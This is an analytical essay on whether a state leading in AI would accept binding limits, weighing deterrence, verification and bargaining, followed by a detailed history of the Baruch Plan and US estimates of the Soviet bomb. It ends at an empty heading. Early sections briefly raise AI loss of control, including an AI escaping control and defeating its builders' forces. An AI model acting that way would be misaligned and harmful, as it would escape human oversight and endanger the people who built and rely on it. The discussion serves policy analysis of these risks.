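# Would a state with a decisive AI lead accept binding limits on itself?

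## The argument that a leader will not bind itself

In arms control, states agree to limit weapons or other sources of military strength. A state that is ahead has less reason than others to take part, because it may lose more from a limit than the states behind it would. This old problem has returned with artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Many researchers expect later systems to outdo people at nearly every intellectual task. The first state to own such systems might gain great power over the rest. It might also suffer a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it.

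Rules for systems like these would mean little without American and Chinese consent. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), hopes for any global approach to safety depend on the two governments, and each sees the other as the problem. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, likewise describes a regime of restraint that grows out of a deal between the two, with each bringing in its allies. The United States is ahead of China, so it is the state best placed to ignore a rule. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as a sign of the mood in Washington: "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". A government that thinks this way may not accept, as law, the limits it wants for everyone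 else.

### Leads, limits and the leader's options

A lead is the time or capability by which one state is ahead of the next. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months. A lead is decisive only if it is so large that its holder could impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep that position. Much of the literature calls this a decisive strategic advantage.

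A binding limit is a restriction a state has accepted as a legal obligation, normally in a treaty in force. A treaty binds the United States only after ratification, which requires the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. A binding limit need not be permanent. Finke examined the exit terms of a range of weapons and environmental treaties and found that they mainly regulate how an unhappy member may leave. For example, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons lets a state withdraw if it discloses the extraordinary events behind its decision. A leader that joins a treaty may therefore give up only its freedom during a notice period, plus some reputation if it withdraws.

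An equal rule is a restriction that applies to the leader on the same terms as to everyone else. It is only one of the things a leader might do about its own strength:

- It can limit itself alone, by closing a programme or never starting one. No other state promises anything, and the leader can begin again when it likes.
- It can issue a nonbinding declaration, a public political commitment that creates no legal obligation.
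- It can accept equal rules.
- It can accept rules that preserve its lead. A treaty that froze every state at its present stock of AI chips would bind the leader in law and keep it ahead.

People who say that a leader will never bind itself usually mean that it won't accept the same limits as its rivals. A leader that agrees to a freeze that preserves its lead has accepted a binding limit but given up very little, so the agreement is weak evidence about whether it would accept equal limits.

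### The argument in five steps

The case for refusing has blunt advocates. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, think it "foolish for the United States to tie its own hands", since other nations would use the time to catch up or even race ahead. Laid out in steps, the reasoning is this:

1. A decisive advantage through AI is attainable.
2. The leader expects to reach it first.
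3. Equal rules would cost the leader that advantage.
4. What the leader gets in return is worth less to it.
5. Nobody can force the leader to accept.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should expect the leader to refuse binding limits. The dispute over whether the advantage is attainable is the most technical, and most of the rest of the argument depends on it.

### Can AI give a decisive advantage?

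*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a view it calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems take over AI research, so progress no longer depends on the number of human experts, and each improvement speeds up the next. A small lead then grows by itself. The leader uses its systems to develop weapons and can soon disarm any rival with little difficulty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a prominent advocate of the view, thinks a lead of only months could be enough, and that the resulting superiority would hold even against nuclear weapons.

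Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this works only under two conditions. The gain in military capability must come as a sudden leap, because rivals could match a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. AI must also undermine nuclear deterrence, which rests on the second strike, a state's ability to devastate an attacker after absorbing a nuclear attack. While Russia and China keep that ability, the United States cannot use superiority in drones, software or wealth to dictate to them on matters for which they would risk nuclear war. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written on AI and nuclear deterrence, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an attacker might remove the second strike by destroying every enemy weapon at once, disabling the networks through which leaders order a launch, or building defences good enough to stop whatever survives.

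The most concrete argument that AI could bring this about is economic. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming a great power has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors runs out of money first. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, an interceptor might cost $100,000, and the advantage would reverse. A leader could then afford dense constellations of satellites to spot submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale expects these savings by the mid-2030s.

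Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware, but the reversal in the example needs a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Pimpale also cites the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two satellite launch companies where research and administration make up between 50% and 70% of spending. Eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts, and Pimpale gives one good example, a satellite navigation instrument that can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. A much richer state might still win if interceptors and missiles cost the same, but these figures fall far short of showing that cheaper weapons would let it disarm a rival.

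The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that a disarming strike could easily fail because it depends on thousands of steps. The attacker has to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same moment, every sensor and missile has to work, and nobody can rehearse the attack. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of a hundred targets has about a 37% chance of destroying them all. One miss can be fatal because, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Lalwani asks whether any president would accept without doubt an AI system's finding that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

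Fearon also rejects the idea of a perfect defence, because a state that fears a missile shield could deliver nuclear weapons by other means. It could smuggle small devices into the other country, or build something like Poseidon, the nuclear-powered Russian torpedo whose development Fearon links to Moscow's worry about American missile defence. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, a state could keep them in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. Fearon's argument is weaker where it relies on Edward Geist's claim, in a book on AI and nuclear war, that combining the sensor data an attacker would need is computationally intractable. A problem can be intractable in general and still have good enough answers in the cases that matter to the attacker.

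Most of the countermeasures take time, and this is where the two sides disagree most. Construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and the boat should be ready in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), and the class will serve until late in the century. A thought experiment published by OpenAI supposes that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Before the last of the twelve boats first deployed, the science of finding submarines would then be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that boat's service life. Lalwani grants that a very fast takeoff in AI could change the calculation. Fearon's argument holds up better under faster progress than one might expect, because decoys and smuggled bombs are quicker to arrange than submarines. But it then depends on improvised deterrents, which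 Fearon admits carry their own dangers.

AI could also damage deterrence without giving any state dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes autonomous weapons that strike command posts quickly, intelligence systems that locate warheads, and AI-assisted military decisions that raise the odds of a major war. A leader that weakened deterrence without gaining dominance would make the world more dangerous for itself as well.

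A decisive advantage over a large nuclear power looks unlikely unless AI advances too fast for the rival to respond. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also doubt it, because so many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes strategic reality from strategic perception. Governments act on perception, so a leader that wrongly believes it has a decisive advantage will refuse limits as firmly as one that is right.

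### Doubts about the rest of the argument

A state that is ahead today may not finish first. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage brief. An essay in Lawfare adds that weapons have always spread quickly among states able to build them, and that AI should spread faster still, which leaves little reward for a temporary lead. Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that a lead in AI will compound. Nobody has yet seen compounding make one state's lead too large for another to close, and a leader seven months ahead has reason to be unsure that it will.

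Whether the leader would keep its advantage under equal rules depends on the rule. Finke considers a cap on the computing power used to train a model, which would not restrict data or algorithms, where a leader may also be ahead. Opponents of treaties argue instead that equal rules would put the leader at a disadvantage in practice. NIPP (2026), the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, published an argument that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat, while American law would make American companies comply. The argument relies on analogies with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union. These are weak evidence of China's intentions, but an American official who finds them persuasive will count an equal rule as a loss.

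Pimpale argues that a leading nation has no incentive to join a treaty from which only the laggard gains. But the leader usually gains too. Katzke and Futerman argue that the power that motivates a race also makes winning it dangerous. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces could, if it escaped control, also defeat those of the state that built it. The sudden leap in capability that would make dominance possible would also make the AI hardest to control. Whoever commanded such a system would also hold enormous power at home, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive it. Anyone who expects the winner to gain dominance therefore needs a separate reason to think that control will be easy, and advocates of racing seldom give one.

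Bargaining can also increase the leader's return from accepting limits. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a laggard could offer concessions until the leader prefers to join. The leader can also make offers to other states through benefit sharing, which means giving them access to a technology's civilian uses, often in return for their accepting limits.

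No court or army can force a nuclear-armed great power to sign an agreement, but other states have some leverage. Advanced AI chips depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose governments could in principle attach conditions to supply. Rivals could also make more serious threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that national leaders who face a rival's AI monopoly may turn to preventive action. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would expressly permit "protective actions" against a state building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. It is unclear whether any government would carry out such a threat against a nuclear power.

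The claim that nobody can force the leader to accept limits is hard to reconcile with the claim that the leader can achieve dominance. If nuclear deterrence holds, rivals cannot force the leader, but the leader cannot use AI to dominate nuclear rivals either. If AI can break deterrence, dominance is possible, but rivals who see it coming have strong reason to act while their own weapons still work. Both claims hold only if rivals stay deterred until the leader disarms them.

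### A test of when the leader accepts

How much these doubts matter depends on their size, and a small calculation helps. The numbers are inventions. Nobody has measured any of them.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the leader, a rival's victory 0, and catastrophe −100. An agreement is worth 60 if catastrophe is avoided and carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, so its expected value is 0.98 × 60 − 0.02 × 100 = 56.8. A confident leader that races has an 80% chance of dominance, a 15% chance of a rival's victory and a 5% chance of catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.80 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 − 0.05 × 100 = 75. The leader chooses the option with the higher expected value, so it refuses the agreement. Each of the other rows in the table changes one thing about the confident leader's situation.

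| Situation | Dominance | Rival victory | Catastrophe | Value of dominance | Racing is worth | Choice against 56.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident leader | 80% | 15% | 5% | 100 | 75 | Refuse |
| Shakier lead | 50% | 45% | 5% | 100 | 45 | Accept |
| Dangerous systems | 60% | 15% | 25% | 100 | 35 | Accept |
| Opposition at home | 80% | 15% | 5% | 75 | 55 | Accept |

Each change reverses the choice, though by very different margins. Opposition at home, from voters or legislators who do not want dominance or will not pay for it, does so by less than two points. If that opposition cut the value of dominance only to 78, the leader would still refuse. Moving a percentage point of probability from dominance to a rival's victory lowers the expected value of refusing by one point, and moving it to catastrophe lowers it by two. With the rival's chances fixed at 15%, the leader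 accepts limits once the risk of catastrophe passes about 14%. With that risk fixed at 5%, it accepts them when its chance of dominance drops below about 62%. Concessions raise the value of an agreement, and an agreement worth 79 instead of 60 would win over even the confident leader.

Aarne and Petrie published a similar test for an agreement that relies on tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. A state then does better outside the agreement if the value of winning, the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance of winning multiply to more than 1. They suggest that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join. But with their example values of 1.5 for winning and 10% for the risk of catastrophe, the product is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so the leader would do slightly better outside.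 The risk would have to exceed about 17% for joining to be the better choice. They also concede that states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, which is a reason to give a rival's victory and a catastrophe different values, as the table does. Fuller models, such as the one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), also make the choice depend on how bad losing control would be.

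The calculation assumes that every party keeps the agreement. Real parties may cheat, so they need verification, a way to check that others are complying. They fear breakout, the secret or sudden abandonment of a limit to gain an advantage before others can respond. If the rival has a 20% chance of breaking out and winning, the agreement is worth 0.78 × 60 − 2 = 44.8 to the leader with the shaky lead. Racing was worth 45 to that leader, so it refuses again. Because parties may cheat, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models joining and complying as separate decisions.

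Analysts disagree about how likely undetected cheating would be. McBride and Thierer think inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, and that no competitor would grant it. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is more hopeful about monitoring frontier systems, because they need so much specialised hardware that other states can tell roughly who has it. He accepts that outward signs alone will not show what the hardware is being used for.

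Fear of attack gives the leader a reason to accept limits. A rival that expects to end up at the leader's mercy may choose preventive war, attacking now to stop the leader from becoming stronger later. If the confident leader faces a 10% chance of such a war, ranked as a catastrophe, and those 10 points come from its chance of dominance, racing is worth 70 − 15 = 55, less than the agreement. The leader could try to calm its rivals by promising never to use its power against them, but it would face the commitment problem, which is the difficulty of making a promise believable when the promiser will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop it.

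### Why look at past cases

Since the true inputs are unavailable, the best evidence of how governments weigh them is what leading powers did when they faced a comparable choice over atomic bombs, battleships, germ weapons or missile defences. Researchers can ask what officials in those cases feared, what others offered them, and whether any promise lasted. AI differs in ways that weaken the comparison. Private companies build it, so a government that wants to limit its own strength must first limit firms it does not own. Patell and Guest think this matters less than it seems, because the state can buy what the companies make, and because Chinese military researchers already treated a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind as an extension of American state power. AI also changes within months, while earlier arms control treaties took years to negotiate. Its strength is also harder to measure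 than a stock of planes or missiles. In 1949, weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of a Soviet atomic test, but Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that a similar way to detect a rival's progress in AI is unlikely. A leader may therefore have to decide about limits without knowing how far ahead it is.

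## The American offer to place atomic energy under international control, 1945–1949

In the autumn of 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs. Within a year it had proposed to dispose of them, hand its plants and uranium to an international body, and let other states punish anyone, including Americans, who tried to build such weapons again. This appears to count against the claim that a leader will not accept equal limits. The proposal failed, and much of the dispute was over who would give up what first and what the other side would still hold at that moment.

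### How the offer came about

On 15 November 1945 President Harry Truman read reporters a declaration he had signed with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada. According to the transcript kept by the Truman Library (1945), the three leaders acknowledged that no nation could have a monopoly of atomic weapons and that no adequate defence against them existed. They promised to exchange basic science with any nation that would do the same. They offered to share the details of industrial production only once enforceable safeguards existed, because largely the same methods produce reactor fuel and bomb material. They also asked for a United Nations commission that would work in stages, completing each one successfully before starting the next. So the United States had already put safeguards ahead of sharing seven months before the Soviet Union refused that order.

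Secretary of State James Byrnes took the idea to Moscow in December. The Soviet government had put atomic energy last on a long agenda. It accepted the commission with one change, making it answerable to the Security Council on matters affecting security. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes this change as more than procedural. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Council but not in the General Assembly, where the majority decided and most members leaned towards the United States.

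The UN General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946, with a seat for each member of the Security Council and one for Canada. Its resolution, *Establishment of the UN Atomic Energy Commission* (1946), asked the commission for proposals on sharing science, keeping atomic energy peaceful, eliminating atomic weapons and safeguarding against cheating. Both sides later found support for their positions in this mandate, the Americans in a clause about proceeding by stages and the Soviet delegate in the elimination of weapons.

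Meanwhile Byrnes had asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, to prepare an American position. The committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired them. J. Robert Oppenheimer was the group's physicist, and the other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. They worked for seven weeks and visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which they produced, is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

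### Ownership instead of inspection

Barnard and his fellow consultants first considered the idea most people had at the time, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check, and they unanimously rejected it. A country allowed to run reactors and enrichment plants is already partway to a bomb, so an inspector has to judge what the operators intend as well as what they do. One estimate was that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take a job that consisted of looking for bad faith. They also pointed out that inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. And a state that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a motive to cheat too.

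The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. An international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. Mining by anyone else would be illegal, whatever the purpose, so inspectors would no longer have to determine what the miners intended to do with the ore. The consultants thought this feasible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and because rich deposits occur only under special geological conditions. Thorium is useful for bombs only to someone who already has uranium.

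The Acheson-Lilienthal Report called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, or building the weapon itself. An international Atomic Development Authority would have a monopoly on these activities. It would also do the research on atomic explosives, because otherwise a country violating the agreement might come to know more about them than the Authority did.

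Everything else was safe enough to leave to governments and companies. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, later, run power stations on denatured fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with something that makes it unsuitable for bombs. The Authority would lease out the fuel and approve the reactor designs. The consultants reckoned that a government that diverted the fuel from one such power station might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. Denaturing was one of the weaker parts of the scheme, since the consultants themselves conceded that a country with enough skill and effort could remove the denaturant.

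The plan kept inspection in a smaller role. The Authority's geologists would need access to any region that new knowledge made interesting. Its engineers would often visit licensed power stations, both to advise the operators and to see what they were doing. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the government concerned to let the Authority in.

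None of this would have stopped a great power from seizing the plants on its own territory. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one state seized those within its borders, its rivals would have similar ones within theirs. Under the finished system, no state would have had bombs, but several would have been able to build them. Every country that received a plant would have been closer to a bomb than it was in 1946, and the system's safety would have depended on early warning.

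### What Baruch added

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch disliked working from a report that was already public, but the Department of Energy says he came to accept it largely as his own. The Authority he described to the commission on 14 June 1946 was close to the one the consultants had designed, although he allowed for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities where they had wanted ownership.

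Baruch's main addition to the consultants' plan was punishment for violations. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) listed offences that would bring immediate and certain penalties, including possessing a bomb, separating bomb material without permission and seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could penalise a state only if all five permanent members agreed. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a long debate in the Council would use up the warning time. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

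Removing the veto would probably have achieved little against a great power. Punishing the Soviet Union or the United States for building bombs would have meant war or something close to it, and states willing to go that far could have done so without a vote in the Security Council. But the change mattered to Moscow because, while the plan was coming into force, the only state with bombs would also have led the majority that decided whether the Soviet Union had broken the rules. A ruling against the Soviet Union would have given an American attack the authority of the United Nations. The United States would have lost its veto too, but during those years no other state could have enforced a ruling against it.

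Baruch also specified when the United States would give up its bombs, which the consultants had left open. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee had written that the plan required the United States to stop making bombs "at some stage", but not necessarily when the Authority began work. Baruch said that manufacture would stop, and existing bombs would be disposed of, once the parties had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set up the punishments. He added that a country giving up a winning weapon would need a guarantee against germ weapons and gas too, and perhaps against war itself. This was not one of his formal conditions, but taken literally, it would have let Washington keep its bombs indefinitely.

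### Gromyko's order

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed an international convention that would prohibit the possession, production and use of atomic weapons. It would also "provide for destruction of existing stores", according to a summary from the Soviet press that Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled home. Governments would wait until the convention was in force before considering how to make sure that everyone observed it. Gromyko refused any change to the veto. At a press conference the next day, a reporter asked Truman about the Soviet plan and the veto, and Truman endorsed Baruch's proposals, "including all the provisions" (Truman Library, 1946).

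The arguments of that summer didn't bring the two sides closer. Gromyko asked why nations should stockpile atomic weapons if all of them agreed to use atomic energy only for peace. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that he wanted each nation to punish violators within its own borders. By 31 July he was denying that he favoured only national action. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said the Security Council could impose sanctions too. The Soviet veto would apply there. He also thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since no inspection could guarantee peace.

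Truman, Attlee and King had said much the same in November, writing that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression. The consultants had also given up on inspection as the main safeguard, but they concluded that something stronger was needed, while Gromyko thought less would be enough. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered Gromyko with a list of earlier bans that had failed, including those on poisoning wells and firing explosive projectiles. The list is a fair objection to relying on a ban alone, but it doesn't show that the United States should have been the last to give anything up.

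### What each side would have held

Neither government published a full timetable. The table below puts the main steps in the order that the American documents and Gromyko's proposal suggest.

| Step | The United States would hold | The Soviet Union would hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *American order* | | |
| Treaty ratified | Bombs, plants and the right to keep making bombs | No bombs, its own atomic project and some new theoretical knowledge |
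| Authority takes control of uranium | Bombs and plants, perhaps still making more bombs | No bombs and no lawful uranium supply of its own, with foreign geologists on its territory |
| Authority builds plants in other countries | Bombs, with the Authority's plants on its soil | No bombs, perhaps with an Authority plant on its soil |
| Control fully effective | No bombs, but plants on its soil and people who have built bombs | No bombs, perhaps a plant on its soil, and little experience |
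| *Soviet order* | | |
| Prohibition in force | No lawful bombs, but its plants and experienced staff | No bombs, and an atomic project that nobody inspects |
| Control measures discussed | The same, with no bombs to bargain with | The same, with a veto over penalties |

The second step in the American sequence would have been the most dangerous for the Soviet Union. It would have lost its own route to the bomb while the United States still had bombs and might still have been making them. If Washington then decided that the controls were inadequate and stopped, Moscow would have revealed its uranium deposits, delayed its own project and gained nothing. It could have expelled the Authority and started again, but that would have been a violation, and it would have had no veto over the punishment. To reassure American readers, Barnard and colleagues wrote that if the plan collapsed at any time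 during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position". Soviet officials could read the same sentence and infer that a collapse at any point would leave them behind.

The United States would also have taken a risk, because it could not take back knowledge once it had shared it. The commission needed some secret theory just to understand the proposals. Acheson's committee estimated that this first disclosure might save as much as a year for a country able to build a bomb in five, though it seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build one that fast. If the talks had then failed, the United States would have kept its bombs and plants but shortened its monopoly. It would have given up more in later stages, and would have shared the knowledge most useful to a rival, how to build the bomb itself, last.

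The Soviet order carried a simpler risk for the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise from a country it could not inspect. It was also demobilising its army and, according to the Department of Energy, saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe. American officials had good reason to refuse. Still, the United States would have kept much of its lead, because a ban on weapons would have left it with the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the people who knew how to use them. It could probably have rearmed faster than any other country could arm. The main danger was that a secret Soviet programme would come close to a bomb before anyone in Washington noticed.

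The order of steps Gromyko proposed is also odd from the Soviet side. With no inspectors in the United States, Moscow could not have known whether the Americans had destroyed all their bombs or hidden some. A government that expected the United States to sign would presumably have wanted to check. Soviet leaders may never have expected an agreement, or they may have cared more about making the bomb illegitimate until they had their own. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an introduction to the Soviet documents, says that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

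### Could they have mixed the two orders?

The obvious compromise was for the two sides to take turns making small concessions, and the American plan left room for this. Barnard and colleagues wrote that control of raw materials had to come first, but that a wide range of schedules for the other steps would work equally well. The choice among them affected only whether governments would accept the plan. The United States could therefore have stopped making bombs on the day the uranium survey began without weakening the system of control, but it never offered to do so. The Department of Energy notes that American officials disagreed about the veto but did not consider concessions on the Authority or the stages.

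The order of steps in the American plan required Soviet leaders to trust that the plan would be completed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they valued the completed plan at 100, a plan that stopped midway at 0, and refusing the plan and building their own bomb at 60. They should then have accepted only if they thought the chance of completion was above 60%. Refusing became more attractive as their own project advanced, and once it was worth 80, they would have needed to be more than 80% sure. Halting American production early in the plan could have made acceptance more attractive by making completion seem more likely and a midway stop less dangerous for them.

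Alternating in small steps would have limited how much a country could gain by cheating on any one step, but the American monopoly would have lasted until the United States gave up its last bomb or a rival built its first. If the United States had given up a tenth of its bombs each time the Authority finished surveying a tenth of Soviet territory, it would still have been the only country with bombs after nine rounds.

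One American official did consider whether halting bomb production would change Soviet minds. In October 1946 Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, spoke privately with the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev. According to the Department of Energy, Sobolev said that his country wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Lindsay concluded that a halt would not make the Russians any more willing to accept inspection. He may well have been right, and in November the American embassy in Moscow also reported no sign that the Soviets would give up their "gigantic atomic research project". But Lindsay's evidence was one conversation, and the United States never tested his conclusion by offering to stop production.

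### The vote and the deadlock

In early December Baruch gave the commission a text for its report to the Security Council. Gromyko sent the text to Moscow in a telegram that the Wilson Center (1946) has translated. In the text, Baruch accepted that outlawing atomic weapons was an essential part of any system of control, but insisted that a single treaty contain both the ban and the controls. This gave the Soviet Union its prohibition in principle without changing the plan's sequence of steps.

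On 30 December the commission voted ten to nothing for the report, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Manuel Sandoval Vallarta, a Mexican physicist, presided, just before his country left the commission. Gromyko took part in the debate for the first time since 17 December. He spoke in English instead of his usual Russian, according to the newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, and gave each delegate a copy of his remarks. In the December debate, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation to the United Nations, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, seven delegations said they would accept the report as drafted, Poland tried to stall, and the Americans pressed for a vote after lunch.

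Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". It is weak evidence of fairness, because none of the other states that voted yes had bombs to surrender, and all of them would have been safer if neither great power had any. The vote also showed Moscow how a body without a veto might judge it.

The majority could not impose the report because it went to the Security Council, where the veto did apply. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, the Council returned the subject to the commission in March 1947, and the commission sent a second report that September and a third in May 1948. In the third, the negotiators admitted that they had reached a stalemate.

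By then some officials in Washington had turned against the plan too. At a cabinet-level meeting in 1947, recorded in papers published by the State Department, Secretary of State George Marshall thought the United States should not break off the talks until it knew what it would do afterwards. George Kennan, his chief planner, said existing policy rested on the principles of the Baruch Plan. Kenneth Royall, the civilian head of the army, said he could not accept this. In 1948 the Americans proposed suspending the commission's work, and the Ukrainian delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, attacked the idea in the UN Security Council.

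In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet delegation changed its position on the order of steps, proposing that states sign one convention on prohibition and another on control and bring both into force at the same time. That removed part of the dispute over sequence, but the two sides still disagreed about what control meant, because Moscow continued to refuse international ownership. On 4 November the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6. On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device, and the talks stopped that November.

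### How equal was the offer?

The completed plan would have barred every state equally from owning bombs, bomb material, uranium or the plants that process it. This was a demanding rule, and the leader would have given up much more than in a freeze. But the United States would still have had people who had built atomic bombs, and Barnard and colleagues wrote that such know-how could be gained only through practice. If the system had broken down and every country had seized the plants on its soil, the Americans would probably have had a bomb first. Their advantage would have faded as the Authority trained scientists from other countries.

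The rules for the transition, however, would have preserved the American lead, and the United States would have had great influence over how long that lead lasted. Baruch promised to give up the bombs when control was adequate and effective, but he left open who would decide that. If the United States decided, the promise would have bound it to very little. The consultants had suggested that the charter might require the Authority to certify its control of raw materials before it moved on to other tasks. A similar certificate could have determined when American production stopped. Baruch allowed that the charter could fix the stages or the means of moving between them, so his plan could have included such a certificate. But Wu called the commission's treatment of the transition "inconclusive", and the delegates never settled how it would work, which was the question that mattered most to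 the Soviet Union.

The United States also never had to accept its own offer. Baruch made it subject to American constitutional processes, and the Senate never had a treaty to vote on. If Gromyko had said yes in June 1946, Truman would have had to ask the Senate to let foreign officials run Oak Ridge. Historians disagree about how sincere the offer was. A policy paper of early 1946 in State Department files shows part of the motive. It argued that American pre-eminence would wane and that the United States should act before others had the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology: Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, a study of the period 1944 to 1951, found that radical schemes of control can win broad support, but that this support is "tenuous and cynical". A government risks little by supporting such a scheme if it expects its rival to refuse.

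## How Washington judged its atomic lead and what it did with it

Some of Truman's advisers in 1945 thought the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb within about five years, while others expected the American monopoly to last for twenty. The United States could wait for better terms if it had twenty years, but if it had only five, it would be trading away something it was about to lose anyway.

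### How long the monopoly would last

The most influential of the long estimates came from General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* traces Groves's figures through the autumn of 1945. In September he told the War Department that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power would need between five and twenty years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need close to twenty years if they worked in complete secrecy. He attached different conditions each time, so the rising numbers don't prove that he was inflating them.

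Physicists who had known their Soviet colleagues before the war mostly expected the Soviets to build a bomb sooner. Leo Szilard told Congress that it might take six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take about five. But as late as 1948 Arthur Compton, who had directed one of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories, said he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. In October 1946 American intelligence predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 and, according to the CIA, barely changed this forecast until the Soviet test.

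Groves thought little of Soviet industry. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that he consulted American industrialists, who told him that the Soviet Union could not support an atomic bomb project. He also knew that a trust he had helped to build controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. This information was secret, so few people could question what he inferred from it, and uranium later turned out to be fairly plentiful. Gordin points out that the shortages Groves predicted did slow the Soviet project, but Stalin could force an impoverished country to pay for a bomb anyway. Groves also seems not to have accounted for the Soviet spies in his own project when making his estimates.

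In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe trace Truman's belief in early 1946 that the American monopoly would last a long time directly to Groves. They add that the project's secrecy rules had stifled Szilard and two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, during the war, who thought the Soviets could find good uranium ore. So when Truman considered an agreement, he probably overestimated the value of what the United States would give up.

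### Why Washington made an offer

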